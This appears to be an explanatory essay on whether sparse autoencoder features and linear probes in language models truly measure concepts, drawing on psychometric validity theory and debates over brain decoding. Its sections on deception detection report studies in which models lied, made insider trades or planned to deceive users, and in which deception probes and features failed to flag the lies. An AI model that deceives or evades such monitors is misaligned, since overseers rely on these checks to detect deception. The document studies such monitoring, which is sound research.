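# Do sparse features measure concepts, or only preserve decodable information?

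## Sparse features, linear probes and the claims made for them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers look at the texts on which each part is active and give it a name such as "Arabic text", "sycophantic praise" or "deception". The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. It became prominent in 2023 and 2024, when several groups found parts they could name, first in small models and then in commercial ones. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, since a reliable "deception" part would let a developer check for deception that may not be evident in the model's text.

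The worry about whether the names are right predates sparse features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers between 2016 and 2019 built a rich catalogue of information present in networks' internal activity. The survey adds that people still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence.

### Activations and linear probes

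A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called the activation and written $x$ below. Single entries seldom have one clear meaning, because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the entries.

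The simplest way to find a direction is a linear probe. Someone collects texts, marks each one as having or lacking a concept (positive sentiment, say), runs them through the model and keeps the activations. The probe gives each activation a score,

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

which means multiplying every entry of $x$ by its own weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. Training picks the weights in $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the positive examples score high. In logistic regression, the usual method, a further function squashes the score into a probability, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the correct labels come out as probable as possible. A cruder recipe sets $w$ to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones, and often does respectably. The language model stays frozen throughout.

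Researchers commonly grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three deceptive answers score 4, 3 and 1, and two honest answers score 2 and 0. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six deceptive–honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well under 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show why one example outscored another.

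*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on labelled lies and truthful answers, then tested them on other kinds of lie told by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A logistic probe two-thirds of the way through the model's layers reached an AUROC of 0.84 on conversations in which the model was instructed to convince the user of something false about itself. That result alone would have made the probe look like a deception detector. But the same kind of probe scored 0.13 on answers in which the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, which means it usually ranked truthful answers as more deceptive than lies.

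### The sparse autoencoder

A probe needs a concept before it can start. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large pile of activations, and it works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of scores:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each score $z_i$ is therefore a weighted sum plus a constant, exactly like a probe's score, with everything below zero cut off. The difference is that no labelled examples went into choosing the weights. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the scores:

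$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction in the same space as $x$. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and a sparse feature is one score $z_i$ together with its direction $d_i$. Training adjusts both steps to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes every active feature, which pushes most scores to zero. It includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking all the scores and stretching the directions to compensate. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but gives a poorer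 copy of the activation. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest $K$ scores.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version of the loss to train three dictionaries on the middle layer of the AI company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

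The loss has no term for concepts. It rewards features for helping to reconstruct activations with few active features, so any match between a feature and a human concept has to be established separately. The word "feature" tends to obscure this because the field also uses it in other ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and circuit components among its uses. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) makes a helpful distinction between a feature, which is a numerical value, and a concept, which is a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have. It calls a feature *interpretable* if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

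### Why people expect features to match concepts

The expectation rests on two hypotheses about how networks store what they learn. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) reduce the hypothesis to two core claims, that a network combines concepts by adding their vectors and that it represents a concept's intensity by the length of its vector.

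The second hypothesis is superposition. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a language model handles far more than a thousand concepts. High-dimensional spaces also have room for an enormous number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these directions to represent concepts, and the overlap causes little interference because any one piece of text involves only a few concepts.

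The price is interference. Suppose an activation is a sum of concept directions of length 1, each multiplied by a strength $c_j$. Reading off concept $i$ by projecting onto its direction gives

$$d_i \cdot x = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first term is the strength of the concept being measured, and the rest is leakage from other active concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses an artificial data set with 16,384 directions packed into 768 dimensions, where the overlap between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. At that overlap, a neighbour active at strength 5 adds 0.75 to the reading for an absent concept. An encoder can remove some of this leakage. For example, adding a constant of −1 would turn 0.75 into −0.25, which ReLU would set to zero.

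If both hypotheses hold, an activation is a sum of a few concept directions, each with its own strength. The decoder's sum has the same form, so training might recover the network's own directions and strengths. It may fail to do so because the hypotheses are false for a given concept, or because training settles on a different dictionary that reconstructs the activations at a similar training loss.

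The evidence on the first of these is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version fails as a general law because there are counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. The survey concludes that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, location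 in the model, concept and data set.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known sparse feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Its history shows how researchers name a numbered feature.

Templeton and colleagues ran a large body of text through the model and the SAE, and ranked the passages by how strongly they activated the feature. The top 20 suggested the label, since they included passages about a huge park next to the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge's round-the-clock protection and setting off in time to see it before sunset. To check the label, they had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the proposed meaning for about a thousand of the feature's activations. The text fitted where the feature was strongly active, but was often about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges where it was weakly active.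 The feature also responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

These checks mostly show that when the score is high, the bridge is present. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably the score rises whenever the bridge is present, and they called their multilingual test a basic check. Other features were also strongly active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", including one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and one for names of landmarks.

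They then fixed the feature's score at ten times its highest observed value while the model was answering, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention is a different kind of evidence from the top 20 passages because it shows how changing the score affects the model's answers, rather than what makes the score go up.

### Three claims about a feature

Saying that a model "has a feature for" some concept can mean any of these:

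1. Decodability: someone can predict the concept label from the features.
2. Measurement: the feature's score measures the concept in the input, so that the score varies because the concept does.
3. Representation: the model itself represents the concept by means of the feature, and uses it in producing its output.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) examines the step from decodability to measurement. It points out that a score can rank every example correctly while also responding to some other attribute that happens to accompany the concept. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which concerns whether people's interpretation of a score is justified. Claiming that the network represents the concept requires evidence about the rest of the network. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the *formation* of a representation (input to activation) and its *use* (activation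 to output), and observe that writers on linear representation often conflate the two.

Deception is a good test case because it is where people most want all three claims to be true. Suppose a feature's automatically written description is "deception", and its score ranks deceptive answers above honest ones in some test set with an AUROC of 0.95. That would strongly support decodability, at least on that test set. In a real result of this general kind, Moustafa and colleagues found that probes reading many SAE features together detected lies about as well as probes reading the original activations.

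Whether the scores measure deception is still an open question, because the deceptive answers in the test set will also differ from the honest ones in other ways. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example. A Llama model was given 149 prompts that invited insider trading, and SAE scores visibly separated the cases where it made the trade from those where it refused. The features that differed most between the two groups had descriptions such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". Scores like these could flag misconduct well in this data set just by tracking talk of trades.

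The labels used to test a feature can also be unreliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model playing a deceptive character may just be following instructions. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to mislead her. A prompt meant to elicit a lie may instead change what the model takes to be true, so that its answer is honest. A feature could therefore match the deception labels perfectly and still be measuring role-play.

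The word "deception" in the feature's label is also ambiguous. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature could measure deception as a *topic* very well and still stay at zero while the model deceives somebody. DeLeeuw and colleagues saw something like this when they had models play a game in which lying about one's faction helps to win. In a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, features described as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive during the lies, though one for secrecy in interactions responded reliably.

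It is also unclear whether the direction represents the concept in the model. The AUROC of 0.95 measures how well an outside observer can classify examples using the score, and it would be the same if no later layer used that direction. Interventions can test whether the model uses a feature, but the results so far are mixed. When Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet planned to lie to the user. DeLeeuw and colleagues turned down more than 100 deception-related features, and also turned some of them up, in a Llama model playing the faction game, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The study was small and the researchers call their findings preliminary, so it does not justify concluding that the model has no deception feature. It does give a reason to doubt that the feature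 descriptions had identified one.

### No answer key

These questions are hard to settle because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, with the direction for each, to check the features against. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that reconstruction and sparsity were stand-ins for what they cared about, and that it was unclear what the "ground truth" objective would be. The right level of detail is unsettled too. A single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, and nothing in the model shows that any of those counts is the correct one. Missing features are also hard to interpret. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

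The nearest substitute is an artificial model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose 16,384 directions, generated activations from them and trained SAEs on those activations, so they could compare each learned direction with the true ones. The linear representation hypothesis holds in that data by construction, which makes it close to the most favorable setting for an SAE, yet none of the designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. Some evaluation methods cannot be checked even this way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) excludes automatic scoring of feature descriptions from its comparison with ground truth, because that scoring needs real text, which the artificial activations lack.

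## Arguments from psychology about what makes a score a measurement

Psychologists have no ground truth to check their scores against either. Because nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety, test designers have argued for about a century over what would justify calling a questionnaire score a measure of anxiety. Most of that argument applies to sparse features with little change.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher notices that one SAE feature is strongly active on glowing film reviews and labels it "positive sentiment". On a set of labelled reviews, the feature's score ranks positive reviews above negative ones with an AUROC of 0.93. What else would have to be true for the score to measure sentiment?

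### Operationalism

One answer, called operationalism, is that "sentiment" just means whatever the procedure records, so nothing beyond the procedure is needed to make its score a measurement of sentiment. The view comes from the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, who created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains. People measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the Moon with the travel time of light. Bridgman thought that these are, strictly speaking, two concepts and should have two names.

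On this view, "positive sentiment" is a name for the output of one encoder reading one layer of one model. The label is therefore correct by definition, but it conveys little. A linear probe, a second SAE and a panel of human raters would each define a different concept, so if the raters judged a review positive while the feature stayed at zero, the two results would not conflict.

*Operationism again* reports Bertrand Russell's 1928 point that if a ruler and triangulation measure different concepts, then so do two rulers, or one person using the same ruler on two occasions. Bridgman's partial answer was to let scientists keep a single name when two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, though he regarded this as a practical convenience. The rule is sensible, but it is hard to say why the agreement should matter unless both procedures measure the same thing.

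Operationalism caught on more among psychologists than among physicists, but most philosophers and psychologists now regard it as extreme. Bridgman's definition has held up less well than his warning that a concept doesn't automatically extend beyond the conditions in which it was first defined. The deception probe described earlier is an example of the problem he was worried about, since it scored 0.84 on one kind of lie and 0.13 on another.

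### Shorthand or hypothesis

In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl pointed out that their colleagues used words like "hunger" in two ways. An *intervening variable* is shorthand for a pattern in the observations. Calling a rat hungry in this sense only summarizes how long it has gone without food and how fast it runs to get some. A *hypothetical construct* has surplus meaning because it refers to something beyond the pattern, such as a state of the rat's body, which would explain the pattern but might not exist.

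Feature labels are ambiguous in the same way. A researcher might use "positive sentiment" as shorthand for a list of passages on which the score was high. If a rave review then gets a zero, the researcher simply adds that to the record. But if the label is a hypothesis about why the score was high on those passages, the zero is evidence against it.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, observed that a bare list of results involves no construct, but that anyone who summarizes the list is already guessing about cases not yet seen. They illustrated this with a personality questionnaire scale designed to pick out hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores also turned up among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, high school dropouts, and nurses whose supervisors described them as "not shy". Cronbach and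 Meehl challenged the reader to write a brief description that covered both the hunters and the actors. Naming a sparse feature from the 20 passages that activate it most strongly is a similar exercise, and a name that fits all 20 may still be the wrong generalization.

### Networks of predictions

If a label is a hypothesis, it needs consequences that someone can check. Cronbach and Meehl's paper, which introduced construct validity to a wide audience, dealt with attributes for which no single criterion can settle what a test measures. They proposed that such an attribute gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of laws connecting constructs to one another and to things people can observe. The laws can be statistical and the network can be sketchy, but some of it has to lead to observable predictions.

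For the sentiment feature, a modest network might look like this:

| What sentiment is connected to | Prediction about the feature's score | Result that would count against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings | Among reviews of one film, the average rises from three stars to four and again from four to five | It rises only when the text contains the words "five stars" |
| Negation | Changing "the acting was good" to "the acting was not good" cuts the score by at least half | The score hardly moves, because it depends on the word "good" |
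| Subject matter | Similar praise for a film and for a dentist gets similar scores | Praise for the dentist gets a zero |
| Politeness | A rude rave outscores a courteous complaint | The courteous complaint scores higher |
| Indirect praise | "I missed my stop because I was still reading" outscores a neutral sentence | The score stays at zero unless there is a positive adjective |
| Language | A faithful French translation scores about as high as the original | The feature is active only on English |

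The researcher could also predict how the model will behave, for example that raising the score will make it more likely to guess that the reviewer will see the film again. If that prediction failed, it would weaken the claim that the model uses the feature to represent sentiment, but only slightly weaken the claim that the score measures sentiment in the text.

Some of these predictions are riskier than others. Meehl (1990) criticized theories so weak that they imply only that one group will score higher than another, or that two variables have a nonzero correlation. An AUROC above 0.5 is a prediction of this kind, and many features would pass. The prediction of "at least half" in the negation row is better because a feature could easily miss it.

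A stronger correlation isn't always better evidence that a score measures what it is meant to. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a scale of attitudes toward the church, whose designers checked that churchgoers scored higher than other people. Finding no difference would have been a serious problem, but so would a perfect match between scores and attendance, because some people go to church without enthusiasm. Likewise, a sentiment score that reproduced star ratings perfectly would be suspicious, because some people write warm three-star reviews.

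The network also exposes disagreements about the concept itself. The score for "Great, another delay" should be near zero if sentiment means the writer's attitude, but high if it means the emotional tone of the words. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem with aggressiveness, where one psychologist means overt assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test works will convince the first that it doesn't. A two-word feature description leaves the intended meaning open, so readers can agree that the label is right while meaning different things by it.

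When a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the score, the theoretical network or the experiment. Suppose the feature works on reviews but not on political speeches. The researcher might drop the label, revise their view of how people express approval in speeches, or notice that the speeches were badly transcribed. Any of these could be right. Cronbach and Meehl call the choice a gamble, but they require anyone who revises the interpretation to test the new version on new data. The researcher may therefore relabel the feature "positive sentiment in consumer reviews", but may not cite the old reviews as confirmation of the new label.

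Their account also helps the case for the feature, because it treats the concept labels as fallible too. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more consistent, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why mercury expands, so touch stopped being the standard. Early intelligence tests similarly gained acceptance by agreeing with schoolteachers, whose opinions psychologists later felt free to overrule. A sentiment feature could in principle replace the labels that crowd workers gave the reviews as the standard. It would first need similar evidence of consistency and a theory that explains why it works, and the only evidence in the example so far is one AUROC.

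Cronbach and Meehl suggested a way to roughly quantify validity. Suppose a researcher defines sentiment as independent of review length, and the feature's score has a correlation of 0.3 with length. Then at least $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the variance in the score has nothing to do with sentiment. If the score also has a correlation of 0.8 with careful human ratings, a tentative lower limit on the share that reflects sentiment is $0.8^2$, or 64%. Sentiment would then account for between 64% and 91% of the variance. The lower limit is tentative because something else, such as exclamation marks, might influence both the ratings and the score. The method also assumes linear relations, which is a poor fit for a score that is zero on most texts.

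Psychologists often don't validate their own measures well. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack reports that few researchers follow the advice to quantify validity with a network, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are different. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity at opposite ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity is agreement between attempts whose methods are as different as possible. They called the second kind of agreement *convergent* evidence.

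Comparing two SAEs that differ only in their random seed mainly tests reliability. Comparing an SAE feature with a probe is a slightly better test of validity, but the probe uses the same activations, so an error in how the model represents a review could shift both scores in the same direction. Human ratings are a better comparison, provided the raters are not the people whose labels were used to choose the feature.

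Campbell and Fiske also wanted *discriminant* evidence, because a test can fail if it correlates too highly with tests of other traits. Their classic case is a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humor and recognition of mental states, had correlations with one another of only 0.23 to 0.31. Their correlations with parts of an ordinary mental alertness test were generally higher, from 0.29 to 0.48 in Campbell and Fiske's table of his data. Thorndike's data therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

 

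The sentiment feature could fail in the same way. A correlation of 0.7 with human ratings of sentiment would be weak evidence that it measures sentiment if its correlation with ratings of politeness were 0.75. The ratings can also be misleading. Campbell and Fiske mention an old finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, presumably because raters who liked a teacher gave higher ratings on everything. A language model that rates the same passages for sentiment and politeness might well do something similar.

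According to Campbell and Fiske, agreement between two clearly different methods is a satisfactory minimum for convergent evidence, but discriminant evidence is never complete. Showing that the score has little to do with politeness and review length doesn't show whether it tracks formality. The practical response is to test first the alternatives most likely to accompany the concept in the data.

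This is a repair of operationalism. Campbell and Fiske still wanted every concept tied to concrete procedures, but to at least two of them, and they took the concept to be whatever those procedures distinctively share. They called this "multiple operationalism" and explicitly contrasted it with Bridgman's rule of one concept per procedure.

### Messick's unified view

Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, combined these ideas in 1989. He defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on scores. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes the modern version of this view, in which the evidence comes from five sources: the content of the test, the processes that produce the responses, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables and the consequences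 of using them.

For the sentiment feature, content evidence would show that the test texts include relief, affection and grudging respect as well as film reviews. Process evidence would come from tracing which words raise the score and how. Evidence about internal structure would show whether the various kinds of positive text behave alike. Evidence about relations to other variables would come from the convergent and discriminant comparisons. Evidence about consequences would cover the effects of using the score. For example, if a company used it to decide which customer complaints to answer first, people who complain politely might wait longer.

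Applied to feature labels, Messick's view implies that validity belongs to an interpretation of the score. "This score ranks English film reviews by how positive they are" might be well supported while "this score shows which customers are unhappy" is not, even though both interpret the same feature. Critics usually object that the view is too broad. If ethics, evidence and usefulness all contribute to validity, it is hard to say when someone has shown that the score measures sentiment.

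### The causal account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They thought validity theorists had focused too much on how people justify their interpretations of scores and had neglected what makes an interpretation true. They also thought researchers should spend less time correlating the attribute with other attributes and more time studying how it affects the scores.

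The measurement claim requires the sentiment of the text to exist as an attribute, while the representation claim requires some state of the model to exist. Few people doubt that some texts are more positive than others, but the existence of the model state is what is in dispute.

Under the causal condition, a score can correlate with an attribute without measuring it. Suppose every positive review on a website ends with the line "Recommended: yes", and the feature is active only on that line. It ranks the reviews perfectly. But if someone rewrites the praise as abuse and leaves the last line alone, the score doesn't change, so differences in the sentiment of the prose were not causing the differences in the score.

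However, the reviewer's feelings about the film did cause the reviewer to choose "yes". If the attribute is the *writer's* sentiment, then it does cause variation in the score, through the last line. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) raises this kind of problem in general form. If it is enough for validity that some variation in the attribute causes some variation in the score, then a survey of leisure travel could be a valid intelligence test, because intelligence may affect income and income affects travel. An intelligence test would also be a valid measure of motivation and mood.

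Tightening the condition doesn't help much. If all variation in the attribute must affect the score, and nothing else may, then practically no test in the human sciences is valid. No sparse feature would be valid either, because ReLU discards every difference below zero and interference lets other concepts affect the activation.

Borsboom and his co-authors could reply that validity and quality are separate, so the travel survey is a valid but terrible intelligence test. Larroulet Philippi considers this reply and sees little use for a category of valid but terrible tests. People call a test valid to approve it for some purpose, and critics would have to say that a test is biased but valid.

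Larroulet Philippi proposes instead that a test is valid for particular uses. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a 17-item questionnaire, may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than in another. But it can mislead in a trial of a new antidepressant, because some items are about sleep, so a drug that only helped people sleep would improve the score. Similarly, suppose the sentiment feature also responds to exclamation marks. We could still use it to compare reviews of two films if the reviewers punctuate alike. But it would be a bad way to check whether a new system prompt makes a chatbot warmer if the prompt also makes the chatbot use more exclamation marks.

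This seems to be the right lesson for features, and much of the causal account still holds. For any purpose, it matters which variations in the text affect the score and by how much, but how much contamination is tolerable depends on the purpose.

### Can a loose network identify a concept?

Borsboom and his co-authors also objected to nomological networks. They argued that psychological theories are so loose that few if any of their terms can be identified by their place in a network. In the sentiment table, for example, enthusiasm and approval would each satisfy nearly every row.

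Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends the older view for AI. The paper is about benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare language models, and about abilities such as reasoning. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are thin partly because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, which is easy to do with a language model. And if a causal structure does exist, it should produce systematic correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least a necessary condition.

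Freiesleben would have researchers write down the network before building the benchmark. For reasoning, they would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which relates reasoning to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and to other broad abilities, such as working memory. They would then build and check a test for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and see whether the scores of many models correlate as the network predicts. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which doesn't fit the network. Either the benchmarks are poor or the human theory is wrong for these systems, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

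Freiesleben rejects the causal account for benchmarks because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Interpretability research might eventually clarify this, but its clearest successes so far involve narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. The objection is fair when applied to causal claims about reasoning, but it is much weaker against the claim that a feature measures the sentiment of a text, because a researcher can inspect and edit the text.

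### Where the comparison with mental tests breaks down

Researchers can study what produces a score more directly in a neural network than in a person. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test to see what their scores depend on, and they cited a study in which brain surgery disrupted patients' performance on a maze but not on verbal tests. With a language model, a researcher can record every step of the computation, change one word and run it again, or alter a single feature and leave the rest unchanged. Earlier trials don't affect later ones, as they can when a person gets tired or remembers them. Such evidence was rare and indirect in psychology but is easy to get from a language model, so researchers have less excuse for stopping at a correlation.

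The score on an anxiety questionnaire describes the person who answered it. It is less obvious whether a sparse feature's score describes the text or the language model. If the sentiment belongs to the text, the model is part of the measuring instrument, like the mercury in a thermometer. But the researcher may instead be studying the model, with the text serving as a test question. Lin draws a similar distinction between using a language model as a research tool and studying the model itself, and argues that the second needs much more evidence. Classifying text may require only accuracy and reliability, but psychological claims about the model can rest on what Lin calls "measurement phantoms", statistical regularities that researchers mistake for real psychological phenomena. In one study of moral dilemmas, relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many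 of the models' apparent preferences.

This also limits how much of Freiesleben's method applies to sparse features. Benchmark correlations compare many models, whereas a sparse feature belongs to a single model and its score varies from text to text. A network for the feature must therefore consist mostly of predictions about texts, as in the table above, and even if all of them were correct, they would not show how the model uses the score.

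The biggest difference is that a psychologist who wants to measure anxiety starts with that concept and writes questions about it, while an SAE produces millions of scores without being given any concepts, and the researcher looks for concepts afterwards. Factor analysis, which reduces many test results to a few underlying dimensions, is a closer parallel. Cronbach and Meehl accepted its factors as a convenient frame of reference, but held that anyone who called them "real dimensions" took on a substantial burden of proof. Revelle, in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, complains that psychologists have often treated the structures in their models as real without meeting that burden. The "San Francisco" feature that became eleven features in a larger dictionary is a reason for similar caution, since a unit's presence in a dictionary is not evidence that the model contains it.

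Searching through so many scores also makes lucky matches likely. Suppose the researcher chose the sentiment feature because it perfectly separated ten positive reviews from ten negative ones. A score that ordered the twenty reviews at random would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of doing this, so about 184 of 34 million such scores would be expected to do it. Real features are inactive on most texts and don't produce random orderings, so the actual number would differ. But the risk of lucky matches is a good reason to follow Cronbach and Meehl's rule and test the label on reviews that weren't used to choose it.

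## Arguments from philosophy about what makes an internal state a representation

Anyone who can count a tree's rings can work out its age, but the rings don't represent its age to anybody. The tree doesn't use the count, and the rings carried the same information before there were people to read them. Similarly, a researcher might be able to identify French texts from a sparse feature's score even though nothing later in the language model depends on that score.

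The psychologists' tests mostly assess whether a score measures something in the text. Whether the model itself represents that thing is a separate question, which philosophers and neuroscientists have debated about the brain.

### Information and representation

The usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another is mutual information. Let $F$ be whether a text is French and $A$ whether a certain feature is active on it. Then

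$$I(F;A) = H(F) - H(F \mid A)$$

where $H(F)$ is the uncertainty about the language before anyone looks at the feature, and $H(F \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose half the texts are French and half English, and the feature is active on 90% of the French ones and 10% of the English ones. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the feature carries 0.53 bits about the language. A feature active on 51% of the French texts and 49% of the English ones would carry about 0.0003 bits, which is still more than zero.

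Information is therefore very common. It is also symmetric, because swapping $F$ and $A$ in the formula gives the same number. The language of a text carries as much information about the feature as the feature carries about the language, but nobody thinks the language represents the feature.

Writers use the word "represent" in incompatible ways. Machine learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a representation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call decodable information "represented" and ask separately whether later computations use it. The neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) use a stricter definition, under which brain activity represents information only if its function is to convey that information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behavior. A feature that picked out French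 texts perfectly but affected nothing else would represent French by Hu and colleagues' definition but not by the stricter one, even if both groups agreed on everything the feature does.

### The dispute over brain decoding

Neuroscientists ran into this problem well before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. In a typical experiment, a volunteer looks at stripes tilted one way or the other while an fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A researcher then trains a linear classifier, which is effectively a linear probe, to predict the tilt from the voxels and tests it on scans left out of the training.

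Many neuroscientists took successful decoding as strong evidence about what brain activity represents. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls that inference the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false. There is a reasonable case for the dictum. If the brain stores information in a code, some part of the brain must be able to read it, and many theories hold that neurons do this by adding up weighted inputs, much as a linear classifier does. So whatever a linear classifier can find should be in a form the brain can use. Researchers already distrusted more powerful, non-linear classifiers because they can extract information that the brain could not.

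Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "greedy" too, because they use any difference between the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, neuroscientists know that the primary visual cortex, V1, represents the tilt of the stripes. Classifiers decode tilt from V1 very well, yet a typical voxel is too coarse to pick out the columns of cells that code for it. The classifier might be using uneven sampling of those columns, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the image. So even when the brain represents the decoded property, the classifier may be relying on something else.

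Trusting only the brain regions where decoding works best can still mislead researchers about where a feature is represented. In one experiment, a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, the area that specializes in motion. Poor decoding is also unreliable evidence that a region lacks a representation. Classifiers failed to recover the identity of a face from scans of certain areas in monkeys' brains, although recordings from individual neurons show that those areas represent it strongly.

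A better defense links decoding to behavior. In a shape-discrimination task, researchers could decode a shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, but only decoding from the lateral occipital cortex depended on whether the volunteer answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues regard such evidence as valuable but insufficient, because the information in a region can correlate with the information the brain uses even if the brain doesn't get it from that region. They would prefer a psychological model that predicts behavior from the structure of the brain activity. For example, two studies found that people categorized images faster when their brain activity lay farther from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

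Part of this criticism is weaker for language models. No neuron receives a voxel's reading as input, but the next layer in a model does receive the activations as input. There is therefore less reason to doubt that later layers could use what a linear probe finds, though whether they do is as open a question as it was for the brain.

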